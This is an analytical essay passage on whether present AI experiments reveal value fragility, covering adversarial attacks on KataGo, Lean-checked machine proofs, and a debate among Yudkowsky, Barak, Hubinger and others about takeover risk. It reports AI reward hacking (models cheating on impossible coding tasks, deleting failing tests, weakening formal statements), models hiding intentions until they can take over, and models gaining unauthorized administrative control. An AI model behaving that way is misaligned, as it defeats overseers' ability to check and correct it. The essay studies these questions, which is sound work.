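The second adversary won more than 97% of its games against the ordinary version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take KataGo over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning at over 99%. Often this estimate drops only one move before KataGo loses the stones.

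The adversary is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it easily. A strong player on the research team learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they rank all players in a single order. This matters for estimates like those of Engels and colleagues, which assume that one number per role is enough to predict who wins. A Guard rated far above a Houdini could still lose to it every time if the Houdini had found the right trick.

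An evaluator's overall skill is also a poor guide to where its errors lie. A human novice, once warned, can defend a ring of stones that KataGo would lose. Adding a weaker judge with different blind spots could therefore catch mistakes that a much stronger judge would miss, if people knew when to trust the weaker one.

### Nine rounds of repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The new versions soon defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against one of the improved versions at 4,096 visits.

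In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own. After they had used it for more than a year, a new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Another adversary found an unrelated way to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against a slightly older version at 512 visits.

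For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Given enough search, KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final version of KataGo, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, using yet another kind of ring. People find the variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the network hadn't learned what they had in common.

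The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network analyses the board mainly through local patterns, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to play at a top human level. It lost 78% of its games against an adversary adapted to it.

The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. Even so, the nine rounds are a reason for caution about relying on retraining to fix a reward model, because each round looked like a success when tested against the attacks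 used in training.

### From Go to values

The comparison with reward models is strongest in showing that better and more plentiful labels do not by themselves remove the kind of error that value fragility requires. KataGo's network learned from games whose winners followed exactly from the rules, so it had none of the mistaken labels that human judges supply. It had an enormous number of examples and became superhuman on ordinary positions, yet it was confidently wrong on some others. A learned measure of human values would have the same problem and would also learn from mistaken labels.

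The comparison is weaker in other respects. The adversary was trained to win, not to maximize KataGo's evaluation, and it received the actual result under the rules after every game. These results guided its search for positions that KataGo misjudged. A policy trained against a reward model gets no such feedback. Training moves it toward outputs that the reward model scores highly, and it may or may not find outputs whose scores are badly mistaken.

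KataGo is a better example of that second kind of optimizer. It searches for moves that lead to positions its own network rates highly, and in normal games more search makes it stronger. This is evidence that a learned evaluator can withstand considerable optimization. But Go favours this result more than most domains do, because the rules can score the final position of every game. If the network overrates a position that often comes up in self-play, KataGo loses games from it and the next round of training corrects the estimate. The weakness involving the ring survived this process because KataGo, playing against itself, rarely or never built the right kind of ring and attacked it.

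Go is also zero-sum, so an opponent has reason to look for flaws. An AI system that pursues a learned measure of value may face no such opponent, apart from people or other systems that hope to manipulate it. The Go results are therefore most relevant to adversarial Goodhart. For extremal Goodhart, they show that a superhuman evaluator can make confident errors, but not how often an optimizer that isn't looking for those errors would run into one.

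### More proofs than anyone can read

In mathematics, the second route is strong enough to let developers optimize very hard. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results, however long the proof is.

Human referees are much less dependable when a model can make many attempts, just as a designer who makes occasional mistakes can end up approving mostly unsafe outcomes. Suppose one in a thousand attempted proofs of a hard conjecture is correct. If a referee wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, an accepted proof has only a 9% chance of being correct. If a proof checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a billion, an accepted proof has about a one in a million chance of being wrong. The checker can also read every attempt, which a referee can't.

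This difference matters because of how much work models now produce. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from specialists in various fields. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, reports results on ten long-standing open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, on the blog thezvi, quotes a company statement that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's public prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized them.

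In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the results without them could contain errors. If a careful referee needed 100 hours per manuscript, reading them all once would take 72,200 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work. Readers of the manuscripts without formal proofs are in much the same position as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, except that more time would help them and they don't have enough. An expert convinced by an argument also has to ask whether the model has become better at proving things or at writing convincing arguments.

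Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a human judge still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. Mismatches are easy to introduce. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless formal version of a hard claim may be easy to prove. A model that writes both the statement and the proof could pass Lean's check by weakening the statement. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof because statements are usually far shorter, but it includes checking every new definition the statement relies on.

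A proof can also be correct and still fall short of what mathematicians want. Scientific American reports that experts spent days going through the nearly 250 pages that accompanied the August results, and many grew frustrated. They said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said in its announcement that nobody had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. Lean can't check whether citations are missing, whether a theorem is interesting, or whether its proof helps anyone understand the subject, so people still had to judge those things by reading.

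### Where there is no second route

Mathematicians therefore have a second way to check whether a proof is correct, but not to check everything else they value in it. Most of what people care about outside mathematics has no such check either. No program can determine whether a school gave its pupils a good childhood or whether a new constitution is fair, and there is no final score to settle these questions as there is in Go.

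One substitute is to wait for the results, but the consequences of a thirty-year economic plan will become visible too late to train the system that proposed it. People will still have to decide whether those consequences were good, and they may depend on the same system for information about what happened.

The other substitute is longer reflection, which is how the untimed readers settled the questions in Wen and colleagues' study. That worked because the answer was in a passage that a patient person could read. If nobody can follow a plan in full, an extra year of reflection may not be enough to judge it. And if people still disagree after long reflection, as Grace expects, there may be no single verdict to treat as the truth.

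A weak judge does the least harm in domains where answers can be checked reliably without it, because developers can train the model on those checks instead. KataGo learned from the results of its games, and a model that writes proofs can learn from whether Lean accepts them. Developers rely most on human approval where they have nothing better. If approval rises from 60% to 70% in one of those domains, an experimenter has no independent count of wrong answers to help explain the rise.

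## The argument that no current experiment reaches the relevant regime

Researchers could run the experiments described so far because a bad result would do little harm. Some sceptics think that, for the same reason, these experiments can't tell us much about superhuman systems. Their argument has four steps:

1. Value fragility appears only in a system that can bring about extreme outcomes or defeat its judges.
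2. No system that is safe to test can do either.
3. The move from safe systems to dangerous ones changes the things that determine how well the future goes.
4. So we can infer almost nothing about that future from present results.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have defended versions of the first three steps. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence won't arise in systems too weak to be dangerous. He added that developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards. MIRI argued in 2025 that many goals are safe for a weak system to pursue but dangerous for one that can take them to extremes. It also said that you can't find out whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

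Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the gap between safe and dangerous AI systems central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI system before the gap can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals. Once a system has crossed the gap, it must never try to kill everyone, because the attempt would succeed.

The strong version of the conclusion is that present results have no bearing on how superhuman systems will turn out. The weak version is that they bear on some of the steps that lead there but can't settle the outcome. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, attributes something like the strong version to Yudkowsky and Soares. His impression is that no progress in alignment could change their minds, because all the evidence for it would come from before AI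 becomes superhuman. He calls this "anti empirical".

Yudkowsky's own statements are closer to the weak version. In 2022 he accepted that people can learn all sorts of things from systems too weak to kill them, but not from a mistake that does kill them. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, replied that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that earlier experiments can't teach them anything. Christiano agreed with the first claim but not the second.

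### Extreme outcomes in small worlds

A commenter on Barak's post illustrates why fragility might stay hidden. Suppose alignment methods always leave a model's goals within the same small distance of humanity's. A model that can't take over the world pursues those goals by doing mostly helpful things. A later model's goals are just as close, but it can take over, so it gets rid of people and rearranges their molecules to suit its goals better.

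Another commenter replied that this is value fragility, which is a different problem from getting alignment methods to work on a dangerous system on the first attempt. A study could therefore show that a method works just as well on larger models without showing that the result is safe. To test for fragility, experimenters have to keep the error in the goals fixed and give the system more outcomes to choose from.

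Present AI systems can already reach extremes in small settings, such as extreme positions on a Go board or the highest scores a reward model gives, without controlling the Earth. OpenAI's experiments on over-optimization drove down the gold score, which stood in for human preferences, using models that posed no threat. The theorems about catastrophic proxies apply even to a railway junction with four possible states. Models can also mislead human judges. Wen and colleagues found that hurried readers accepted about two-thirds of a trained model's wrong answers.

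The mechanisms behind fragility therefore appear in less powerful systems too. But the sceptics are right that no experiment has shown a small error in values destroying everything people care about, because no test world contains all of it.

*Alignment is not solved* raises a more practical worry about judges. Researchers still read models' outputs to make training data and evaluate progress. Once models do things that researchers can't follow, the essay warns, the work will feel more like raising a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. Its author's team spent a good part of 2025 working on how to oversee hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. Their best guess is that the labeled tasks of this kind that they have don't benefit from reasoning. If so, the tasks on which researchers can measure success may be unlike the ones on which they most need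 to measure it.

### Giving a safe system a dangerous option

The safety of a test depends on how capable a system is, what it can reach, and what it believes. Researchers can therefore deliberately misalign a model that is too weak or too well contained to do much damage. They call such models *model organisms*, as the AI publication Transformer explains in *No, alignment isn't solved*, after the species biologists study, such as fruit flies. Because they know what is wrong with the model, they can measure whether an alignment method fixes it.

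In 2022, Yudkowsky granted that experiments on present models could help, but only if researchers foresaw all the later problems, reproduced them early, and found solutions that still worked when the real problems appeared. Wen and colleagues' detector of flawed programs failed even though the same approach had worked on a model deliberately trained to write them, which is discouraging for that last condition.

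Researchers might also mislead a model about its chance of taking over. A commenter on Barak's post imagines a model whose chance rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try to take over once it believes the chance is 23%. If nobody intervenes, the model appears safe for 22 days. If the developers can make it overestimate its chance by five points, it tries on day 18, and they will probably stop it and learn something.

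The same commenter sees many problems with this plan. Nobody knows the model's threshold or can reliably measure what it believes about its chances. If it waits until it believes it has a 99% chance of success, the same trick provokes an attempt that succeeds 94% of the time. Even in the favourable case, where each experiment has an independent 18% chance of disaster, running five would bring the chance of at least one disaster to 63%.

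A fake opportunity, with no chance of success, would be much safer. But it works only if the model believes it is real, and models increasingly recognize tests.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes a harder case in his reply to Barak. In this case, models above some level of capability can reliably hide their intentions, while takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only models that hide their intentions badly, but their methods would have to work on all the others. Greenblatt calls this scenario relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. He still expects that researchers will probably be able to study scheming models in advance, though he thinks the work could easily go badly.

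### Gradual progress and the first critical try

Barak mainly objects to the idea of one sharp transition. AI capabilities have grown continuously, if exponentially, and different skills pass the human level at different times. He describes a series of models that do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager. Developers learn from each model before they align the next. If they fail, he expects to see many failures of growing size long before one that could kill everybody. (He doesn't think AI will be safe by default, and he expects that developers will need new alignment methods.)

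Barak argues that the failures would stay hidden only if models concealed their true intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. If hiding is difficult, the arithmetic supports his argument. A model that hides its intentions 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 opportunities to slip, and about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000.

But hiding may be easy, because a model that is waiting for a better opportunity only has to do what an aligned model would do. MIRI points out that even relatively unintelligent people can usually lie low. A model with slightly wrong values may also have nothing to hide if being helpful is still the best way to serve those values.

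Yudkowsky replied to Barak that even with gradual progress, there is still a gap between the stage where people can observe their failures and learn from them and the stage where failure kills them. In another discussion, he compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature, what people learned from the hatchling has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down.

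Gradual changes can also have sharp effects. Another commenter on Barak's post uses the example of exponential growth, where a quantity shrinks toward zero if the growth factor is below one and grows without limit if it is above one. After a thousand steps, a factor of 0.99 reduces the quantity almost to nothing, while 1.01 multiplies it by about 21,000.

Barak can accept all this because, as one of his readers noted, he seems to agree that lessons from safe systems need to carry over to dangerous ones, and to argue that they will. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thinks sceptics need to explain why the lessons wouldn't carry over. He says that pointing to a difference in conditions isn't enough, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

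In reply to Shlegeris, Yudkowsky supposed, as a rough count, that two dozen things change between safe systems and dangerous ones. If researchers notice early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance, the remaining six will surprise them. He also doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions found on safe systems would work the first time on dangerous ones.

If 18 prepared solutions all have to work, and each does so independently with probability two-thirds, the chance of success is about one in 1,500. At 95% each it is 40%, and at 99% it is 83%, not counting unforeseen problems. But this calculation treats every failure as fatal. If each of the 18 problems had two independent safeguards that each worked 95% of the time, the chance of at least one working for every problem would be 96%. That figure would be lower if the two safeguards tended to fail together.

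### A few years with nearly human systems

The number of surprises depends partly on how much time researchers get. Shlegeris argues that if systems roughly as good as people at programming and research exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the world will be very different by the time the superhuman ones arrive. He thinks three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Barak adds that people would use these systems to defend themselves and to study how to control AI. Yudkowsky doubts that a couple of extra years would be enough, and he doesn't expect AI companies to use them well.

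Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast *AI 2027*, also expects fairly continuous progress, but too fast for people to learn much along the way. In a comment on Barak's post, he said that before a successful takeover, he doesn't expect to see an AI system scheme against the company that built it, take over a data centre or win the trust of the company's leaders, and cause more trouble before getting caught. If he did expect such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control systems that powerful.

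OpenAI's models have since done something partly like this, gaining administrative control of an internal software system in the months before the July 2026 cyberattacks. They don't seem to have been trying to take over, so the episode falls well short of Kokotajlo's example, but it fits Barak's prediction of visible failures that grow in size. Rogero reports that OpenAI patched the flaws it had found and continued training, which gives sceptics a reason to doubt that people will use the warnings.

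### Good behaviour under rising pressure

People who think alignment is going well by default also find support in the record so far. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, observes that language models have become smarter and better at following their developers' intentions as developers have applied more reinforcement learning to them. He also cites an experiment in which training against a lie detector cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%. In a reply to Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that people who made the older case for doom predicted ruthless optimizers, and that the failure of this prediction should lower our confidence in the rest of their case.

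Sceptics can question the record itself. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks, even when the prompt asked it to report unreasonable tasks instead.

They also doubt that a good record will last. A commenter on Barak's post said that techniques often look sound under light optimization and fail under more, as with over-optimization. Barak agreed that things can get worse with scale, but expects people to be able to see it happening. In OpenAI's experiments, however, the proxy score looked fine and only the gold score showed the decline, so people will see such problems coming only where they have a trusted measure of true value.

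Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. He would even find it a close call whether to trust the values that Claude 3 Opus or a median human would reach after idealized reflection. Yudkowsky replied that Claude had covered no more than a millionth of the distance to human values. He expects that, given unlimited options, none of its underlying preferences would lead to what a reflective human would want. Hubinger answered that Claude would probably defer to what people would want on reflection. Another commenter objected that, by this standard, a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would do even better.

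Hubinger and Yudkowsky disagree about what Claude would choose with unlimited options, and its good behaviour with ordinary options is compatible with both views. The sceptical argument is therefore very strong on this question. Hubinger himself warns in his essay against inferring from Claude's good behaviour that alignment will stay easy.

### Short tasks and long ones

Present tests also use much shorter tasks than the superhuman regime would involve. A model that can write only a paragraph can't show how it would develop a character over a whole novel, so nobody can tell whether its developers gave it the right preferences about character development. A chatbot may give good advice about a business plan, but carrying out the plan for months would give it many more chances to trade one value against another or to secretly follow a different plan. Good behaviour on tasks that take minutes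 or hours is therefore weak evidence about behaviour on tasks that take months.

Barak expects this gap to close gradually as well. By his rough reading of METR's measurements, the length of the tasks that models can complete quadruples every year. At that rate, models would go from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month in a little over two years, and to tasks of one working year in about four. If the length doubled every four months instead, these steps would take about 18 and 32 months.

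Developers would release many models in that time and could check whether alignment got worse as tasks got longer. In SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the program, which suggests that alignment might get worse and that careful testers would notice.

But to get models to complete longer tasks, developers will probably train them on longer tasks, and Hubinger thinks this training could also change the goals that models pursue.

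### The hard parts that Hubinger thinks nobody has met

Hubinger takes a middle position. He worries because researchers have mostly met the easy versions of the problems that could make alignment hard. In his view, present evidence doesn't rule out that alignment is as difficult as the Apollo programme was. This is how he saw the main difficulties in November 2025:

| Difficulty | What had appeared so far | His estimate in 2024 that it would prove catastrophic |
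|---|---|---|
| Overseeing systems smarter than people | Some transcripts too long to review easily without AI help | None given |
| Misalignment from pre-training alone | Very little, even in much larger models | 5–10%, since lowered to 1–5% |
| Misaligned personas | Several cases, all easy to detect | 10–15% |
| Training on long tasks in the real world | Almost nothing, because developers did little of it | 20–25% |

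The table's first row may already be out of date. Hubinger wrote that people could still understand models' behavior by reviewing it directly. Since then, models have produced mathematics faster than experts can check it.

A *persona* is a character that a model has learned to play. A weak model will play a superintelligent AI badly, so training won't reward that persona. As models become more capable, training may begin to favour such personas. Hubinger fears that a misaligned persona of this kind would hide much better than the melodramatic blackmailers researchers have found so far.

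Training on long tasks worries him most. Training a system to run a company for years, for example, rewards it for gaining resources and influence. Enough such training could produce an agent with stable long-term goals. Most such agents would have reason to look aligned, to keep training from changing their goals. Once an agent looks aligned, training based only on results puts no further pressure on its goals, which could then be almost anything.

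Garriga-Alonso disputes the later parts of this story in his reply to Hubinger. He says that training doesn't pick at random from all possible agents, and that models that start from human text may accept correction if their developers teach them to. Developers can also check a model's reasoning and internal activity as well as its results. Hubinger hopes so too, and thinks each of his scenarios is less than 50% likely.

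Hubinger thinks researchers can probably start studying the effects of training on long tasks now by using model organisms, even though the problem hasn't appeared naturally. He also expects that developers will eventually have to align a system in one attempt, without being able to tell reliably whether they succeeded. Their best evidence would come from having tried the same training procedure on model organisms, where they could tell whether it worked. This responds to the claim that safe tests can't reach the relevant regime, but it depends on artificial cases resembling natural ones, which Yudkowsky doubts.

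### Some bearing or none

Hubinger's estimates are evidence against the strong version of the argument, because a result from safe models changed his view of one possible route to disaster. In 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that pre-training alone would be catastrophic. He lowered that estimate after pre-trained models grew much larger and still behaved like predictors rather than agents with goals of their own.

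Sceptics also cite present results when those results are bad. Yudkowsky has cited Claude models that delete failing tests instead of fixing the code as a sign that alignment techniques are already failing. A commenter defending the sceptical side under Barak's post rejected the charge of ignoring evidence and wrote that there is plenty of evidence that current methods will fail. But if such failures count against the methods, their absence would have to count at least slightly in the methods' favour.

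Bad results can count for more than good ones, because a method that fails on easy problems will probably fail on hard ones, while one that succeeds on them may still fail on harder ones. This supports the weak version of the argument, but that version should allow that evidence about a step toward an outcome is also evidence, however faint, about the outcome. Present experiments can't settle what a superhuman optimizer would do to human values, but they can change our estimates of how likely some routes to a worthless future are.

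### What would change each side's mind

Barak asked whether any evidence from current AI systems would change the sceptics' expectations. One commenter asked for near-zero failure rates on tasks that models can already do, with models almost never lying in their reasoning, deleting a whole codebase or refusing a request they should accept. The commenter would also be impressed if people fully understood the inner workings of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by present standards. Another reader recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares want major advances in interpretability, good governance and models that accept correction on hard tasks, and predicted that Barak would find these demands too high.

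MIRI describes a theory for predicting, from a system's behaviour in training, how it will behave once it has real power. But MIRI adds that people could fully test such a theory only by giving a system that power.

Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique will work one day and fail completely after one more short training run, as in the book's story. A sudden failure like that, after several generations of models had shown no warning signs, would be strong evidence against his view. He also allows that superintelligence may require a completely different approach from scaling up current systems, though he thinks it would then be further away.

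Hubinger's proposed experiments on long tasks could test some of these expectations. Researchers could train models to run a simulated business for a week, a year and then ten years of simulated time, using the same alignment method each time. They would then offer each model what looked like a real chance to seize control. Barak would presumably expect any misconduct to increase gradually from one model to the next, while Yudkowsky and Soares would expect little warning before a model judged that it could win. A steady increase would weaken the case for a sharp transition. If every model behaved well, the sceptics could reply that the models had recognized that the offer was fake.

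## How far a present-day result should change one's belief

If sceptics and optimists both expect a model to turn down a chance to seize control, its refusal won't settle their disagreement. A result favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first.

Call human values *robust* if strong optimization for a slightly wrong version of them still preserves most of what people want, and *fragile* if it doesn't. Write R and F for these hypotheses and E for the result of an experiment. Bayes' rule then gives

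$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(F\mid E)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid F)}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It turns the odds someone gave before the experiment into the odds they should give afterwards.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that values are equally likely to be robust or fragile, and a system would pass a certain test with probability 0.95 if they are robust and 0.90 if they are fragile. A pass multiplies the odds of robustness by only 1.06, raising its probability from 50% to 51%. A failure is twice as likely if values are fragile, so it raises the probability of fragility to 67%. A sharper test might have pass probabilities of 0.90 and 0.40. A pass would then raise the probability of robustness to 69%, and a failure would raise the probability of fragility to 86%.

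Before the sharper test, the same person should see a 65% chance of a pass. Their estimates of robustness after a pass or a fail, weighted by the chance of each, average exactly 50%, so they can't expect in advance that the test will move them in a particular direction. Carlsmith describes people who started worrying about AI risk only after trying a new model such as GPT-4. He says this change makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so soon, or if they received other unexpected evidence.

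A test that catches every real danger is still almost useless if it also flags nearly everything harmless. *Evading Causal Disanalogy* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1996) discusses a claim that all of the roughly thirty chemicals known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats at high doses. It also cites research in which 19 of 20 chemicals that are probably harmless to people caused cancer in rodents. If both figures were right and a chemical had a 50% chance of causing cancer in people, a positive result in rodents would raise that chance to just 51%.

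LaFollette and Shanks dispute the first figure too. In an older analysis, long-term feeding and inhalation studies had detected only 12 of 26 known human carcinogens. With that figure, a positive result would lower the chance to 33%. (The error rates come from separate studies in the 1980s, so they don't measure how good any one test is, least of all a modern one.)

### Failures with other causes

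Many experiments on present models fail for reasons unrelated to strong optimization. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model answered half of 84 test questions correctly at training step 15 of 476, but only a third at step 45. By the end of training, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on a larger set of questions had fallen by 43 points.

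The reported divergence in those first 45 steps stayed below 0.01 nats. If that figure covers whole answers, it is too small to explain the early drop, because a policy that close to the starting model could differ from it in accuracy by at most about 8 points. The figure may instead be an average per token, which would total about 2 nats over a 300-token answer. Or the test may have used only the model's most likely answers, which small changes can flip. In each case, the optimization was weak. A reward that a model can game this early would probably fail whether human values are robust or fragile.

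Say that some share of runs fail for such reasons under either hypothesis, and that the others behave as in the two tests above. A failure is then weaker evidence of fragility:

| Runs that fail for unrelated reasons | Fragility after failing the first test | Fragility after failing the sharper test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 86% |
| 10% | 57% | 77% |
| 30% | 52% | 66% |

The unrelated failures reduce the probability of a pass by the same proportion under both hypotheses, so passes are rarer, but each should change one's belief as much as before.

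Experimenters can find some of the unrelated causes by adding a control. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school math problems and rewarded them for answers that a judge model accepted. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 33% of new problems both before and after training, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 47% to 58%.

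It would be natural to conclude that the judge's mistakes had kept the policy from improving. But when Wang repeated the training and rewarded only correct answers, this policy still made no clear gain. A policy of 1.5 billion parameters did gain about 5 points with correct rewards and nothing with the 7-billion-parameter judge, so there the judge probably did make the difference. (Some weaker judges did obvious damage. With one of them, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.)

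Successes can mislead in the same way. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 training steps. The accuracy of its most likely answers rose by only 3.5 points, which was within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy give those answers more often.

### Fragility that leaves no trace

*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that people can't form a likelihood ratio unless they can imagine the world as each hypothesis describes it. This is hard to do for value fragility because its defenders disagree about what, if anything, should go wrong at 10 nats.

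We can split fragility into two versions. In the visible version, trouble appears at present scale, and a system passes the sharper test with probability 0.40. In the hidden version, trouble appears only in much stronger systems, so a present system passes with probability 0.90, the same as if values were robust. If we start with 50% on robustness and 25% on each version of fragility, a pass raises the probability of robustness to 58% and lowers that of visible fragility to 13%, but it also raises that of hidden fragility to 29%.

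After three independent passes, the probability of robustness is 65%. Without the hidden version of fragility, it would be 92%. Further passes can't raise it above 67%, because they rule out only visible fragility and leave the odds of robustness against hidden fragility at two to one. Changing those odds requires a reason to think that present systems do, or don't, resemble later ones.

### The extrapolator's circle

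Biologists have the same difficulty when they test chemicals on animals to learn about people. To know that rats are a good model for people, they seem to need the knowledge about people that they hoped to get from the rats. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, calls this the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries*. LaFollette and Shanks had argued earlier that the evidence needed to justify an animal model would also make the model less useful.

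One response is to assume that the model resembles the target until someone finds a relevant difference. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Shlegeris demands that sceptics explain why lessons wouldn't carry over, and a similar objection applies if nobody has looked very hard for the differences.

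A good track record isn't conclusive either. LaFollette and Shanks imagine that rats and people have responded alike to 80% of the chemicals tested so far. This would support an 80% forecast for the next chemical only if the tested ones were representative of the rest. Even related chemicals can have different effects, and in one family only 35 of 65 chemicals gave rats tumours. Similarly, an alignment method that has worked on five generations of models has been shown to work only on models that people could still check.

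Steel replies to the circle that researchers don't need to know the whole mechanism in the target. They can compare the model and the target at the stages where important differences are likely, especially late stages that any effect must pass through. *Models and mechanisms* calls this method *comparative process tracing*.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers hadn't found the same effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Feeding people aflatoxin to settle the question would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species metabolize it. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. This made the rat the better model, even though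 no one had traced the whole process in people.

The same approach can help with reward models. Researchers would compare the top of the ranking, since an optimizer finds its outputs there. Bad outputs may have reached the top because of biased labels, too little data, or a correlation between quality and length. Researchers can test for improvement without tracing every cause, by using tasks with known answers to check whether the true value of top-ranked outputs rises with the size of the reward model.

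Researchers can compare which wrong answers a small model and hurried human judges accept. If they accept mostly the same ones, the model is a reasonable substitute for those people in that task, but otherwise it may be a poor one.

These comparisons still don't cover every case. At 100 nats of optimization, the top-ranked outputs may be ones that nobody has seen at 10. A system that could seize control of its own reward wouldn't need a judge's approval, so its effects would bypass the judging stage.

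*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) raises a more general objection. Researchers had data on people who had eaten aflatoxin, but policymakers often want to predict the effect of something that has never happened in the place they care about. If a region has never had free bed nets, there is no local data on whether people would sleep under them or use them for fishing. Similarly, no one has observed a superhuman optimizer acting on the whole of human life.

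Khosrowi's partial remedy is to test parts of the mechanism. Researchers could expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask residents what they would do with a net. Some parts of the superhuman regime already exist. For example, mathematicians could try to find errors in machine-written proofs too long to read in full, and Lean could then show which proofs had errors.

Testing a system's parts works less well if the intervention changes the system. Trott retells Steel's example of a Malaysian village where an irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. Then landowners rented harvesting machines to clear the fields in time for the second crop, and poorer villagers lost wages. An accurate study of the village before the project could have missed this. A powerful AI system might likewise change how people judge its work, for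 instance if they came to rely on it for most of their information.

### What makes a test informative

A test is more informative when the rival hypotheses predict different results and experimenters can rule out other causes. Fixing predictions in advance helps, because a flexible curve chosen afterwards will usually fit the data whichever hypothesis is true. It helps most when the predictions cover optimization power beyond the range of the earlier data, where robust and fragile values are more likely to produce different results. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula passed such a test, though only a short distance beyond that range.

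Wang fixed a specification before each stage of the study and recorded a *hash* of it, a short code that would change if anyone edited the document. One comparison tested the view that a judge takes longer to fool when it is further ahead of the policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one, so the smaller policy should have taken at least as long to fool its judge if the view were right. It did so 3.5 times sooner, and a second pair of models also contradicted the view.

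If each policy had faced only one judge, Wang couldn't have made these comparisons. An informative experiment therefore needs policies and judges of several sizes, paired in many combinations. Wang's twelve combinations were still too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from the effect of its lead over the policy.

An experiment also needs measurements at many stages of training. In the creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, one policy learned from an off-the-shelf reasoning judge and another from a version of that judge with extra training. The policy that learned from the extra-trained judge reached a higher peak, but at step 460 it trailed the other by 501 rating points to 542. Someone who tested only at that step would have concluded that training the judge was a mistake.

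Experimenters should hide the right answers from the judge, as in the studies of outmatched judges, and search deliberately for bad outputs with high scores. But finding some isn't strong evidence of fragility, because a determined attacker could find flaws in a learned evaluator under either hypothesis. A search that always succeeds can't distinguish between the two, much like the test in which rodents got cancer from almost everything. Measuring how often ordinary training finds the same flaws is more informative.

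Experimenters should say what result would count against their own view. If a theory explains a model's good behaviour and its bad behaviour equally well, neither is evidence for it. *Lessons from a Chimp (2025)* compares research on scheming AI systems with earlier attempts to show that apes can learn language, and recommends that researchers use control conditions, state their theories more clearly and rely less on anecdotes.

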